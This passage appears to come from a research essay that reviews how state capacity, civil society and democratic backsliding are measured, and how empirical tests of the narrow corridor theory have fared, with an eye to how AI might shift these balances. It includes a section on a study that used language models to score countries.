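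| Measure of state capacity | Democracy | Democracy squared | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bäck and Hadenius's own | −0.004 | 0.001 | Falls, then rises |
| QoG's index of government quality | −0.004 | 0.001 | Similar, but less certain |
| Hanson and Sigman | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | No clear relationship |
| V-Dem's impartial officials | 0.003 | −0.0002 | Rises, then levels off |

The effects are small because each covers a single year, and the model assumes that most of a country's capacity carries over to the next. If they accumulated, the first effect would reach roughly −0.06 and the last roughly 0.08. So one measure suggests that the first steps towards democracy weaken a state, another that they strengthen it, and a third that they do neither. Vaccaro found much the same when every measure covered the same countries, so the differences did not come from the choice of countries.

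Measures with such high correlations can disagree like this because the correlations compare countries' levels of capacity, which differ so much between the best and worst governed countries that every measure picks up the difference. Bäck and Hadenius's model controls for the previous year's capacity, so its results depend mostly on how countries change. A test of AI's effects would also be about change, so the high correlations give little assurance that the measures would agree in it.

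The measures also differ on particular countries, especially those in the middle of the scale. The most extreme case in Vaccaro's comparison is Belarus in 2009, which scored 0.68 on Hanson and Sigman's index and 0.13 on V-Dem's rating of impartial officials. Both scores are defensible, because the government controlled society tightly and its officials bent the rules. But on the corridor graph, the first score would put Belarus well up the vertical axis and the second would put it near the bottom.

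In *Good data on good government*, Dolan (2024) paired three measures of state capacity with three of liberal democracy for 153 countries and examined whether the relationship was curved. The result depended mostly on the measure of democracy and much less on the measure of capacity. However, Dolan compared countries' levels, and measures of capacity agree best on levels.

Dolan ranks China, the theory's main example of a despotic state, only 46th for state capacity, behind Botswana and Bulgaria. Singapore ranks 9th and the United Arab Emirates 27th. China's low rank could support Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that constrained states become the strongest in the long run. It could also mean that the measures understate what China's government can do, since several of them count good conduct as well as competence.

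### Which measures would pick up AI

Two uses of AI show how much the choice of measure matters: a tax office that audits every return automatically, and a police force that can identify anyone in the country from a camera image.

| Measure | Automated tax audits | Identifying anyone by camera |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue as a share of income | Rises, unless the government cuts tax rates | Little change |
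| Hanson and Sigman | Small rise | Little change |
| O'Reilly and Murphy, four ratings | Little change | Could fall |
| Brambor and colleagues | No change | Rises only if the state also sets up a new population register |

Tax revenue is the most promising measure for the first case, but a government may use the extra money from better audits to cut tax rates, so capacity could increase with no change in revenue. Hanson and Sigman's index includes several tax indicators, but they would not all respond equally to better audits. The V-Dem rating of a state's revenue source runs from 0, for a state that cannot raise revenue, to 4, for one that relies mainly on taxes on income, profits or sales. A country at 4 cannot score higher, however good its audits become. A World Bank rating of tax administration reflects how well information systems work, but it covers only 72 countries.

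Gains in state capacity from identification by camera are harder to measure. Hanson and Sigman count police officers, but this count has a correlation of only 0.03 with their index, partly because weak governments often hire more police. If cameras let a government manage with fewer officers, the count would fall while the police became more powerful. Their method also assumes that the link between each indicator and capacity stays the same over time, but AI could change that link by letting a state do more with the same money and staff. The V-Dem rating of territorial control has little room to rise in countries whose governments already control nearly all their territory.

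Lindvall and Teorell's advice to measure resources has the same weakness, because a count of officials or a budget does not show how much more each official can now do. Measuring results avoids this problem, but results also depend on how people respond. Protests might become less common because the police have become better at preventing them or because people have less to protest about.

*Constellations of State Fragility* (2025), a dataset from two German research institutes, is more current and covers 2005 to 2024. It scores states separately on authority, capacity and legitimacy, so a police state can score high on authority and low on legitimacy. Authority means control over the use of violence, which the dataset measures partly through deaths in battle and murder rates. A government that already has few murders and no armed rebels would therefore gain almost nothing on this measure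 from being able to identify every person at a demonstration.

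## How the power of society and civil liberty are measured

Researchers have better data on the power of the state, the vertical axis of the corridor graph, than on the power of society, the horizontal axis. Tax offices and census bureaus leave records, but nobody records how far people could resist their government. Most datasets on society's power cover either the freedoms that the state allows or the protests and memberships that someone has counted.

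### Rights, activity and potential

Civil liberty covers what a state's laws and police allow people to do, such as found a union, publish a newspaper or march through the capital. This differs from what people actually do and from what they could do if the government provoked them. The corridor theory's power of society is closest to what they could do, because in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a society that could mobilise gets its share of income even if nobody marches.

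The difference is easiest to see in a quiet country. Imagine three countries that each had a handful of small protests last year.

| Country | What the state permits | What people did | What they would do if the government cancelled an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | Protest is legal and safe | Very little | Most would protest |
| Resigned | Protest is legal and safe | Very little | Hardly anyone would protest |
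| Frightened | Police arrest protesters | Very little | Many would protest, if they expected others to come |

A count of protests gives the frightened, contented and resigned countries the same score. An index of rights separates the frightened country from the other two but gives those two the same score, although only people in the contented one could stop their government.

Foa and Ekiert (2017), in *The weakness of postcommunist civil society reassessed*, report that participation in strikes and demonstrations fell in every post-communist country after the upheavals of 1989 to 1992. It fell most in the most democratic and the least democratic countries, so a sharp drop in protest is very weak evidence of which kind of country it happened in. In some of the undemocratic countries, disputed elections later set off the "coloured revolutions", in which large movements formed quickly and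 then faded.

One way to measure potential is to ask people whether they would protest. The World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries, asks whether they have joined a peaceful demonstration or would do so. *Is Civil Society in Post-Communist Europe as Weak as Commonly Claimed?* (Foa and Ekiert, 2011) combines the two answers, so it also counts people who would protest but have had no reason to. But in countries where people are afraid, they may not trust the interviewer, and they may not know whether they would protest, because that depends on how many others would. The survey also takes place only about every five years and does not always cover the same countries, so it could easily miss when, for example, facial recognition began to deter people from protesting.

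### What the main indices contain

V-Dem's core civil society index goes back to 1900. Bernhard, Tzelgov and colleagues (2015), in *The Varieties of Democracy Core Civil Society Index*, built it from three questions that V-Dem puts to its experts:

- how tightly the government controls which organisations may form and operate, from 0 to 4
- how severely the government represses them, from 0 to 4
- how many independent organisations there are and how active people are in them, from 0 to 3

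Two of the questions concern what the state permits and one concerns what people do. None concerns what people could do.

Venezuela shows the effect of this mixture. Its score fell sharply under Hugo Chávez, who governed from 1999 to 2013, because experts saw more repression and tighter control of organisations. Their rating of participation did not change between 1959 and 2012, despite several mass mobilisations in the 2000s. Bernhard and colleagues treat the fall in the score as a sign that the index works, and the index does record how the government behaved. But it is a much less convincing measure of society's power, because most of the change came from the state. The participation rating avoids that problem, but its scale is too coarse to detect gradual change, since Venezuela's rating stayed the same for half a century.

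V-Dem's civil liberties index averages three parts: freedom from killing and torture by the state, private liberties such as movement and religion, and political liberties such as free expression and association. Two questions in the political part, about control and repression of organisations, also make up most of the civil society index. The two indices therefore cannot serve as separate measures of society's power and civil liberty. But V-Dem publishes the answers to each question separately, so a researcher can build measures that do not overlap.

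Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, scores countries on 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties and classes each as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Its analysts meet to agree on the scores. The civil liberties indicators cover expression, association, the rule of law and personal autonomy. They are a reasonable measure of liberty as an outcome but a poor measure of society's power, because a country would score very well if its people were free to organise but never did.

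Counts of protests come mostly from news reports, which researchers or software search for events. Careful counting is expensive, and the most ambitious project that Bernhard and colleagues found covered only Hungary, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan over thirty years. Software can cover the whole world, but any count from the news also depends on what journalists report. If a country has 100 protests every year, and government censorship cuts the number its newspapers report from 60 to 30, the count halves even though people protest as much as before. A researcher could then mistake a loss of liberty for a loss of society's power.

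People may protest more because they are better organised or because they have more to resist, so more protest does not necessarily mean a stronger society. In Foa and Ekiert's data, protest in Hungary increased after 2004 while protest in Poland declined over the long run. V-Dem now classes Hungary as an autocracy and Poland as a democracy.

### Was post-communist civil society weak?

In *The Weakness of Postcommunist Civil Society*, Howard (2002) concluded that civil society was significantly weaker in post-communist countries than in other democracies, old or new. Much of the evidence for this view came from surveys of which associations people belonged to. Foa and Ekiert used other measures and got different results.

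| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Membership reported in surveys | Low, with little change |
| Registered non-governmental organisations | Grew by 400% in Poland from 1989 to 1994 |
| Membership of international organisations per 100,000 people | Rose from 5.5 in 1990 to 57.8 in 2003 in central Europe and the Baltic states, against 24.9 in southern Europe |
| Interest in politics | Higher in central Europe and the Baltic states than in western Europe |
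| V-Dem's core civil society index | No weaker than in other regions from 1989 to 2012 |

None of these results is conclusive. Registers of organisations still list groups that have stopped meeting, and some groups existed mainly to receive foreign grants. V-Dem's result partly reflects a change in the state, since post-communist governments had become as tolerant as others.

Foa and Ekiert then tested which measures predicted how democratic a country would be ten years later, given how democratic it already was. Among countries that had begun a transition to democracy, one standard deviation more participation in demonstrations, petitions and boycotts was associated with a score about 0.7 points higher on a Freedom House scale that spans 12 points. Membership of associations did not predict later democracy. In a smaller sample of former communist countries, the effect of protest was larger,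 and there was weak evidence that membership was associated with slightly less democracy.

Activity in one decade was related to rights in the next, which is good evidence for measuring what people do separately from what the state permits. A researcher who had relied on membership alone would have concluded that civil society hardly mattered. The relationship is weaker evidence that protest causes democracy, because people protest more where they expect to succeed, and a regime that is about to give way may encourage both the protests and the later reforms.

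### How V-Dem turns ratings into an estimate

About five experts answer each of the three civil society questions for a given country and year. V-Dem does not simply average their ratings, because one expert's 3 may be another's 2. It assumes that every country has a true position z on a continuous scale, which each expert perceives with some error e. An expert gives the rating k when

τₖ < z + e ≤ τₖ₊₁

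where the τ's are that expert's own cut-offs between one rating and the next. A computer estimates the positions, the cut-offs and the reliability of every expert together. Experts whose ratings often move in the opposite direction from their colleagues' count for less.

Suppose two experts rate a country whose true position is 0.6, and ignore their errors. One is generous and the other strict.

| Expert | Gives a 2 for positions between | Gives a 3 for positions between |
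|---|---|---|
| Generous | −0.6 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 1.2 |
| Strict | 0.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 2.0 |

The generous expert gives a 3 and the strict one a 2. Both ratings fit any position between 0.2 and 1.0, so the estimate will be in that range. More experts with different cut-offs would narrow the range. In practice the experts also make errors, so V-Dem uses a computer to draw many plausible positions and publishes a central estimate with an interval around it. The interval widens when experts disagree, and V-Dem carries this uncertainty through to its indices. Experts who rate more than one country help put all the countries on the same scale.

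An important weakness of the method is that it assumes each expert's cut-offs stay the same over time. Suppose both experts raise all their cut-offs by 0.5 while the country stays at 0.6. The strict expert still gives a 2, and the generous expert now gives a 2 as well. The method still uses the old cut-offs, under which two ratings of 2 fit only positions between 0.0 and 0.2, so the country's score falls although nothing in the country has changed. The interval does not reveal the error, because the experts now agree.

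### Have the experts become gloomier?

In 2024, Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argued that something like this may have happened to experts around the world. Newspapers write much more than they used to about democracies in decline, and experts read newspapers. Little and Meng therefore looked for evidence that requires little judgement, and found hardly any sign of a global decline:

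- Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s.
- The vote shares of winning presidential candidates have declined, if anything.
- Leaders tried to evade term limits in 60 of the 234 cases from 2000 to 2018 in which a limit applied, with no clear trend.
- More journalists have gone to jail since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008.

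They combined twelve such indicators in an index, which was near its all-time high in 2020. They acknowledge that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that these indicators miss, but think bias explains at least part of the difference.

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied that most of the index's twelve indicators concern elections, while today's would-be autocrats mostly target the press, the courts and civil society. Turkey adopted term limits while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was concentrating power, and the index would have counted them as an improvement. Also, 43% of the index's yearly country scores lack at least a quarter of the indicators.

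These are serious objections for anyone interested in civil liberty, which Little and Meng say their indicators mostly leave out. A government that used surveillance to stop protests before they began could leave all twelve indicators unchanged. The trend in attacks on journalists is also ambiguous. Little and Meng suggest that states that control their courts can silence critics by jailing them, while leaders of semi-democratic countries resort to harsher methods. Fewer murdered journalists and more jailed ones might therefore mean that repression has become more capable.

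Knutsen and colleagues also looked for bias directly. They admit that their model could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once. But general pessimism among experts can't easily explain the results on its own. It should lower scores everywhere, yet from 2012 to 2022 electoral democracy clearly fell in only 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and did not clearly change in more than 100. Scores for freedom of expression and repression of civil society fell most often, and those for the conduct of elections least often.

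Another test by Knutsen and colleagues is weaker. V-Dem lets experts revise their old ratings, and fewer than 1.4% did so for any question from 2019, with no general shift towards pessimism. They argue that experts who had grown more pessimistic would have lowered their ratings of earlier years too. But experts who didn't notice their standards becoming stricter would have no reason to revise old ratings, and would rate each new year more harshly.

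*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, of whom 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the world before one about their own country, and the rest did the opposite. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), those asked about the world first rated their country's trend at 0.31 and the others at 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thinking about global democracy did make experts significantly more pessimistic about the quality of their country's restaurants, which the survey included for comparison.

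The experiment cannot rule out the bias that Little and Meng describe. Changing the order of two questions is a small influence compared with years of headlines, which every expert in the survey had already read. Marquardt and colleagues therefore also compared experts' opinions with their ratings. They estimate that experts as pessimistic as those in the survey would lower a country's scores by 0.03 over about a decade, and equally optimistic ones would raise them by 0.04, with each question scaled from 0 to 1.

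Marquardt and colleagues consider this effect small, but the decline it might explain is also small. The average country's score for liberal democracy has fallen by only about 0.04 since 2012. Their estimate probably overstates the bias, since watching democracy fail at home may itself make an expert gloomy about the world. Even so, shared pessimism could plausibly account for a good part of the fall in the average score, though not for the much larger falls in countries such as Hungary.

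*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, proposes linking observable facts to expert scores as a check on bias. A general mood among experts that lowers every country's score equally does little harm to a study of AI, because it cancels out when researchers compare countries. A greater worry is that experts who have read a lot about AI surveillance may mark down the countries known for using it, whether or not people there have become less free.

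### The latest scores and the start of the decline

V-Dem classifies 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies in 2025, but so many are close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. From 2015 to 2025, repression of civil society organisations worsened in 39 countries and government censorship of the media in 44.

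V-Dem's liberal democracy index scores countries from 0 to 1. How much the average score has declined, and when the decline began, depend on how much weight each country gets.

| Weight given to each country | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

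Weighting by population is useful for describing how most people live, but it makes the result depend heavily on India and China. The corridor theory is about countries, so an average that weights each country equally is more relevant to it. In that average, the decline is much smaller and began later.

Freedom House reports the same trend. *Freedom in the World 2026* (Baker and Vaughan, 2026) found that freedom declined in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row, with 54 countries getting worse and 35 getting better. In total, 21% of people live in countries rated Free, down from 46% two decades ago (Freedom House, *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025*, 2026). Much of that drop comes from India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population and which Freedom House moved from Free to Partly Free in 2021. Media freedom, personal expression and due process have deteriorated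 most over the twenty years (Freedom House, *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit*).

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so on all of these measures the decline began at least ten years before generative AI was in wide use. Older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, spread during the decline. The number of countries becoming more autocratic peaked at 50 in 2021 and has since fallen slightly. This is not evidence that AI has helped, because some countries, including Russia, left the list when they had become stable autocracies, and V-Dem often adds recent cases later, once small yearly declines have added up.

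The population-weighted average fell by about 0.12 between 2003 and 2025, or roughly 0.005 a year. At that rate it would have fallen by about 0.016 between 2022 and 2025 even without AI, so any test of AI's effect has to allow for this earlier trend.

Comparing countries with more and less AI could also mislead. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had one of the steepest declines in 2025, and V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. Nord and colleagues attribute the decline to the rapid concentration of power in the presidency, and estimate that Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year. Researchers who ignored this could easily mistake the decline for an effect of AI.

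## How the corridor theory has fared against data

Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory with historical cases they chose themselves. Other researchers have since plotted dozens of countries on the corridor graph and checked how each country's position later changed. The results are mostly unfavourable to the theory, but they depend heavily on how the researchers measured the power of the state and of society, and on where they drew the corridor's edges.

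### Does balance make both sides grow?

If the Red Queen effect is real, state capacity and the power of society should both grow where they are evenly matched. Murphy and O'Reilly (2023), in *The Expansive Corridor*, plotted each country's historical path and tested whether a closer balance predicted later improvements in both. They found very little evidence that it did.

They measured state capacity with their own four-part index, in which a strong but lawless state scores badly. They measured the power of society with V-Dem's rating of participation in independent organisations, a sensible choice because it shares no components with that index.

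Hanioğlu and Yücel (2023), in *Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor*, used the same measures to follow 48 countries from 1855 to 2015. They scaled both measures so that zero is the average, drew the corridor as a band around the diagonal, and divided the graph into five zones. Two zones are outside the corridor, one above it and one below. Inside the corridor, the "poor end" is where both measures are below average. The rest is the favourable part, which they split into two zones by whether the state or society is ahead.

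The table gives the percentage of countries starting a decade in each zone that were in each of the five zones ten years later.

| Zone at the start | Above | Poor end | Favourable, state ahead | Favourable, society ahead | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the corridor | 72.7 | 9.3 | 11.8 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Poor end | 13.4 | 64.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Favourable, state ahead | 0 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 15.5 | 0 |
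| Favourable, society ahead | 2.7 | 0.7 | 11.0 | 78.1 | 7.5 |
| Below the corridor | 1.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 8.7 | 77.6 |

Hanioğlu and Yücel compare how often countries entered each favourable zone from the poor end of the corridor and from outside it. Countries above the corridor moved into the state-led zone in 11.8% of decades, compared with 4.5% for countries at the poor end. Countries below the corridor moved into the society-led zone in 8.7% of decades, compared with 6.0% for countries at the poor end. Hanioğlu and Yücel conclude that a developing country has better prospects outside the corridor than at its poor end.

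This conclusion is stronger than the data support. Countries at the poor end had a 10.4% chance of moving into one of the two favourable zones, which is lower than the 16.1% for countries above the corridor but slightly higher than the 9.3% for countries below it. The counts are also small, since 10.4% corresponds to 14 moves in 134 decades.

Parts of the table favour the theory. Countries in the state-led favourable zone were still in the favourable part of the corridor ten years later 98% of the time, and countries in the society-led favourable zone 89% of the time. Countries at the poor end left the corridor in 25% of decades. This exit rate is a problem for the basic model, in which two weak but evenly matched sides grow together, but it fits Acemoglu and Robinson's variant in which the corridor disappears when both capacities are low.

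The most damaging result is that, with few exceptions, both measures rose over the 160 years in countries outside the corridor as well as inside it. In the model, a side that falls too far behind shrinks to zero, but Hanioğlu and Yücel found no country outside the corridor that moved much closer to either axis. A worldwide trend could explain some of this, since people everywhere became more literate and governments copied one another's ministries and schools. If the average country gained 0.10 in a decade and a country outside the corridor gained 0.05, that country would be falling behind the average even though its score rose. Comparing each country with others in the same decade would show whether this happened.

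Some countries are also in surprising zones. Japan is above the corridor in every decade, although it has been a democracy since the late 1940s. China, the book's main example of a despotic state, is above the corridor in only seven of its 17 observations, and below it in five. Japan's position may reflect the quiet-country problem, because a rating of activity is low where people could organise but seldom need to. China's probably reflects the capacity index, which is lower for governments that ignore the law.

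### Traps

The theory also implies that countries get stuck outside the corridor. Çule and Fulton (2025), in *State and social power in post-communist countries*, looked for such traps in data from 1996 to 2022. They argue that nobody can test the theory directly, because the available data measure the quality of government rather than the power of the state or society. They therefore estimated both kinds of power by factor analysis, using a method like Hanson and Sigman's but with two hidden quantities instead of one. They then used cluster analysis to group countries with similar values of both.

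The countries fell into three groups, which the researchers identify as despotic, paper and inclusive states. As the theory predicts, the despotic group attracted countries, and Russia is the main example. Countries stayed in the inclusive group only if state and society were both powerful and fairly balanced, and Hungary failed to stay. No group resembled the theory's absent state. Countries where both sides were weak, such as Albania, seemed stuck as paper states.

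The test cannot identify the hidden quantities on its own, because if two of them fit the indicators, their sum and difference fit equally well. The researcher has to decide whether to interpret the data as "state power and society's power" or as "overall quality of government and which side is ahead". Cluster analysis also produces groups even when countries are spread evenly, so finding three groups is weaker evidence than finding that countries move towards one of them.

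Finding no absent state among post-communist countries is only weak evidence against the theory, because communist governments had spent decades suppressing the independent groups that might keep a state weak. In Hanioğlu and Yücel's data, by contrast, Honduras is below the corridor in every decade and Haiti in 87% of them. The paper state is a more serious problem because the formal model has no such trap. However, 26 years is too short to tell whether a country is stuck or just changing slowly.

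Acemoglu and Robinson also predict that escape becomes harder with time, which nobody has tested. A test could start from Hanioğlu and Yücel's table, in which countries above the corridor stayed there in 72.7% of decades. If that chance never changed, about 20% of them would stay there for five decades in a row. The theory implies that more would.

But finding more would not be enough to confirm it. Suppose half the countries above the corridor leave easily and half hardly ever do. The first half soon leave, so the chance of leaving falls over time among those that remain, even though no single country's chance has changed. A good test would separate countries that were always unlikely to leave from countries that became less likely to leave because they had stayed so long.

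### Scores from language models

Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, tried to avoid the shortcomings of existing indices by asking AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba to place countries on the graph. The models scored 12 countries decade by decade up to 2020. For each decade, a model first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened the state or society. It then scored state and society from 0 to 10, using a fixed description of what each score means and its own scores for earlier decades. The exercise took a few hours and cost about $15.

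The models placed most countries where the book puts them. Britain, France, the United States and India fell inside the corridor, China and Iran above it, and Lebanon and Somalia below. One exception was Zambia, which Songhori had listed as a candidate paper state but the models placed in the corridor because of its peaceful transfers of power since 1991.

This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the models' training data almost certainly included discussion of the book, and the scoring instructions named it. When Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models, listed events in Britain in the 1830s, it added that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as an example of movement within the corridor. The models could therefore have reproduced the book's conclusions without assessing the history independently.

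Songhori also compared Claude Opus 4.8's scores with V-Dem's, using V-Dem's core civil society index for society and its rating of territorial control for the state. The table gives the median rank correlation across the 12 countries. A rank correlation is 1 if two series always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Side of the balance | Levels | Changes from one decade to the next |
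|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| State | About 0.4 | 0.14 |

Changes are a better test than levels, because two series that both rise over two centuries will have correlated levels even if their changes don't match in any decade. For changes in the state's power, the correlation was 0.15 or lower in seven of the 12 countries, including three where it was negative.

The problem is probably V-Dem's territorial rating, which is so close to its maximum that it can hardly change. The rating is the percentage of a country's territory where the state is the pre-eminent authority. In data that Murphy and O'Reilly used for an earlier article, it averaged 91.5 out of 100 from 1970 to 2010, with a standard deviation of 10.1, so the maximum is less than one standard deviation above the average. V-Dem's experts even rated Iran in the 1880s near the top, although the language models rated it a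 weak state. Both may be right, since a ruler can be the highest authority in a province without being able to count its people or tax them.

The ceiling also affects the tests of balance, because the territorial rating is one of the four parts of Murphy and O'Reilly's index. Once a state controls nearly all its territory, its score can change only through the other three ratings, two of which concern whether officials obey the law. Growth in an established state's measured "state capacity" therefore largely reflects greater legal restraint on its officials.

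Another reason to be cautious about the agreement with V-Dem on society is that V-Dem's scores are public and were almost certainly in the models' training data, along with many articles that discuss them. A model could match V-Dem by reproducing scores from its training data. Songhori therefore treats the match as consistency with expert opinion, not proof of accuracy, and suggests testing models on invented histories. Researchers could also compare a model's scores with ratings that V-Dem published after the model's training ended, although the model and the experts would still draw on much of the same history.

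The four models can also share mistakes. Songhori used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far they agreed about changes. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it was 0.66 for society and 0.68 for the state. By convention, researchers draw tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80 and firm ones only above that. The models agreed least about the Indian state, at 0.16, and Lebanese society, at 0.34. Translating the instructions into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish or Arabic moved the scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points, but the models often still reasoned in English.

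The scores are an easily produced first draft that experts could correct, and they cover an aspect of state power that the territorial rating omits. They are not a test of how the theory works, because Songhori did not examine whether balanced countries later grew faster than others.

### What a defender could reply

One reasonable objection to these tests is that researchers drew the corridor's edges by hand. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the edges depend on how hard it is for state and society to build capacity, so they differ between countries and move over time. In Colonescu's (2026) *Fragility and regime stability in a state–society dynamic model*, the corridor's width also varies, depending on how intense the contest between the two sides is. Random shocks can push a country out of the corridor, and are more likely to do so when conditions are more volatile. Hanioğlu and Yücel accept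 that their edges are provisional and plan to estimate where countries go from the paths of their neighbours on the graph. But the objection has little force against *The Expansive Corridor*, because its main test used the balance between the two sides and did not need an edge.

Another complaint is that the measures mix the two axes, because restraint also raises a state's score on the capacity index. This could help explain why both measures rose together almost everywhere, inside and outside the corridor.

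The mixing also makes balance, the difference between the two indices, hard to measure accurately. Suppose random error accounts for a tenth of the variation in each index, and the indices have a correlation of 0.7. Subtracting one index from the other cancels most of what they have in common but not the errors, which then make up a third of the variation in the measured gap. A simple regression on that gap would understate its effect by a third. This bias matters, but it would not by itself make a large effect disappear.

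The defender can also argue that average growth is the wrong thing to test. In the worked example, a country at (1, 1) is perfectly balanced but does not grow, because both sides have reached their maximum. A country at (0.50, 0.90) is less balanced but inside the corridor, and both its sides are growing by about 0.12 per unit of time. Comparing the two would suggest that balance slows growth.

A fair test compares countries that have the same level of either state capacity or society's power. If society's power is 0.30 in two countries, the theory predicts that it will grow by 0.17 where state capacity is 0.50 and shrink by 0.02 where state capacity is 0.90. The theory therefore predicts that balance matters, once the test allows for how far each country still has to go. Acemoglu and Robinson could blame a poor result on the measures, but they cannot say that their theory made no prediction.

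### Must a strong state come first?

Huntington and Fukuyama offer a rival to the corridor theory, arguing that a country should build its state before it becomes democratic. Fukuyama calls this the road to Denmark, after a country that followed that order and became rich. On this view, politicians who win elections in a weak state use public money to reward their followers, because no competent bureaucracy stops them.

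Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues (2021), in *One Road to Riches?*, tested the argument on about 180 countries from 1789 to 2019 and found little evidence for it. An earlier working paper, *Stairways to Denmark*, describes three of the tests. The first checks whether democracy is worse for economic growth where the state is weak. The second matches similar countries that made different choices. The third predicts growth from the order in which countries built their institutions.

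Denmark grew faster than many poor countries that became democratic early, but it also differed from them in other ways. A more relevant comparison is between a weak dictatorship becoming democratic now and the same dictatorship waiting, which helps only if the dictator builds a better state. In *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, Gjerløw and colleagues argue that few dictators do, and that those who succeed, as in China, are very reluctant to give up power. They add that voters may be most useful in weak states, where little else restrains a bad ruler.

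Gjerløw, Knutsen and Wig (2022) report results on economic growth in *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States*, and say they have not tested whether building the state first prevents civil war or makes democracy more stable. Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First?*, tested the effect on democracy, using V-Dem data from 1789 to 2015 and eight versions of the state-first argument. They found that democracies with better bureaucracies were more likely to survive and deepen. State capacity, which they measured separately, had no robust effect on either outcome.

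Newer work makes a similar distinction between administration and force. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience*, summarise a study by Andersen, Knutsen and Svend-Erik Skaaning of how democracies break down. Where officials were hired on merit and applied the law impartially, elected leaders were less likely to dismantle democracy from within. Control of territory and the number of soldiers per person did not reduce that risk, and neither kind of capacity reduced the risk of a military coup.

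These findings are useful, but the measures behind them limit what we can learn about the corridor. Impartial officials who refuse a president's illegal orders themselves restrain the state, so unsurprisingly, democracy lasts longer where there are more of them. The coercion result is also less informative than it appears. It relies partly on the territorial rating, and if most democracies score near the top of that rating, they differ too little for an effect to show.

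Murphy and O'Reilly (2026), in *Sequencing institutional development*, tested whether state capacity predicted later economic freedom and democracy in 99 countries from 1975 to 2020. They used Granger causality tests, which check whether past changes in one variable improve predictions of another beyond what its own past provides. A rise of one standard deviation in state capacity predicted a rise of more than one standard deviation in economic freedom over 15 years. State capacity did not predict democracy.

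That last result could mean that state capacity has no effect on democracy, or that it has opposite effects in different countries that cancel out, as the corridor theory allows. The evidence against the state-first argument is therefore not evidence for the corridor theory. Gjerløw and colleagues' finding that order hardly matters for economic growth is slightly awkward for Acemoglu and Robinson, who think that a state that gets too far ahead of society ends up both despotic and less capable. The conflict is only slight because economic growth is neither liberty nor state capacity. *Digging deeper into state democracy nexus* (2023), a United Nations University working paper, calls the evidence on how state capacity and democracy affect each other inconclusive.

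### Where the three predictions stand

The corridor theory has done worst on its most directly tested prediction, and nobody has yet tested the prediction that matters most for AI.

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| State capacity ends up highest where state and society are balanced | Murphy and O'Reilly found very little sign that balance predicts growth in both; Hanioğlu and Yücel saw growth inside and outside the corridor | Doubtful |
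| Escape gets harder the longer a country is outside the corridor | Çule and Fulton found that the despotic group attracts countries, but did not test the effect of time | Mostly untested |
| The same pro-state shock is more likely to make a country despotic if its state was already stronger | Acemoglu and Robinson's comparison of Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro | Untested |

Ranking countries by state capacity would bias a test of the prediction about balance in the theory's favor. Constrained states such as Denmark top most capacity indices, but several of those indices include constraint in their scores. Growth is a harder test, and the theory has not passed it so far. I would not call the theory refuted, because the measures are poor enough to miss a moderate effect. But researchers studying AI should not assume that the corridor exists, or that they know where its edges are.

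To test the prediction about shocks, researchers need a shock that reached several countries for reasons unrelated to their politics, and a measure of how strong each state was beforehand. War is a poor choice because strong states are more likely to start wars and weak ones are more likely to suffer them. A technology invented abroad is better, if researchers can find out who used it.

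## How far earlier technologies moved states and societies

Railways can move both strikers and the soldiers sent against them. In July 1877, railway workers in Martinsburg, West Virginia, stopped the trains after a wage cut, and within two weeks the strike had spread along the lines to Baltimore, Pittsburgh, Chicago and St Louis. President Rutherford Hayes sent federal troops by train to put it down. Both sides could do things that had been impossible fifty years before, and nobody could have predicted from the technology alone which would gain more.

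A technology shock is a new technology that changes what the state or society can do and that arrives for reasons unrelated to the contest between them. Railways changed what both could do, but they were often built for political reasons. British officials in India, for example, laid many lines after the rebellion of 1857 to move troops. If the districts along those lines later had fewer uprisings, the railway may have prevented them, or officials may have laid track where they were already in control.

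Researchers therefore look for an accident in how a technology spread, such as a lottery, or a hill that blocks a radio signal. If the accident affects the outcome only through the technology, economists call it an instrument, and they estimate the technology's effect by a division:

effect of the technology = (instrument's effect on the outcome) ÷ (instrument's effect on use of the technology)

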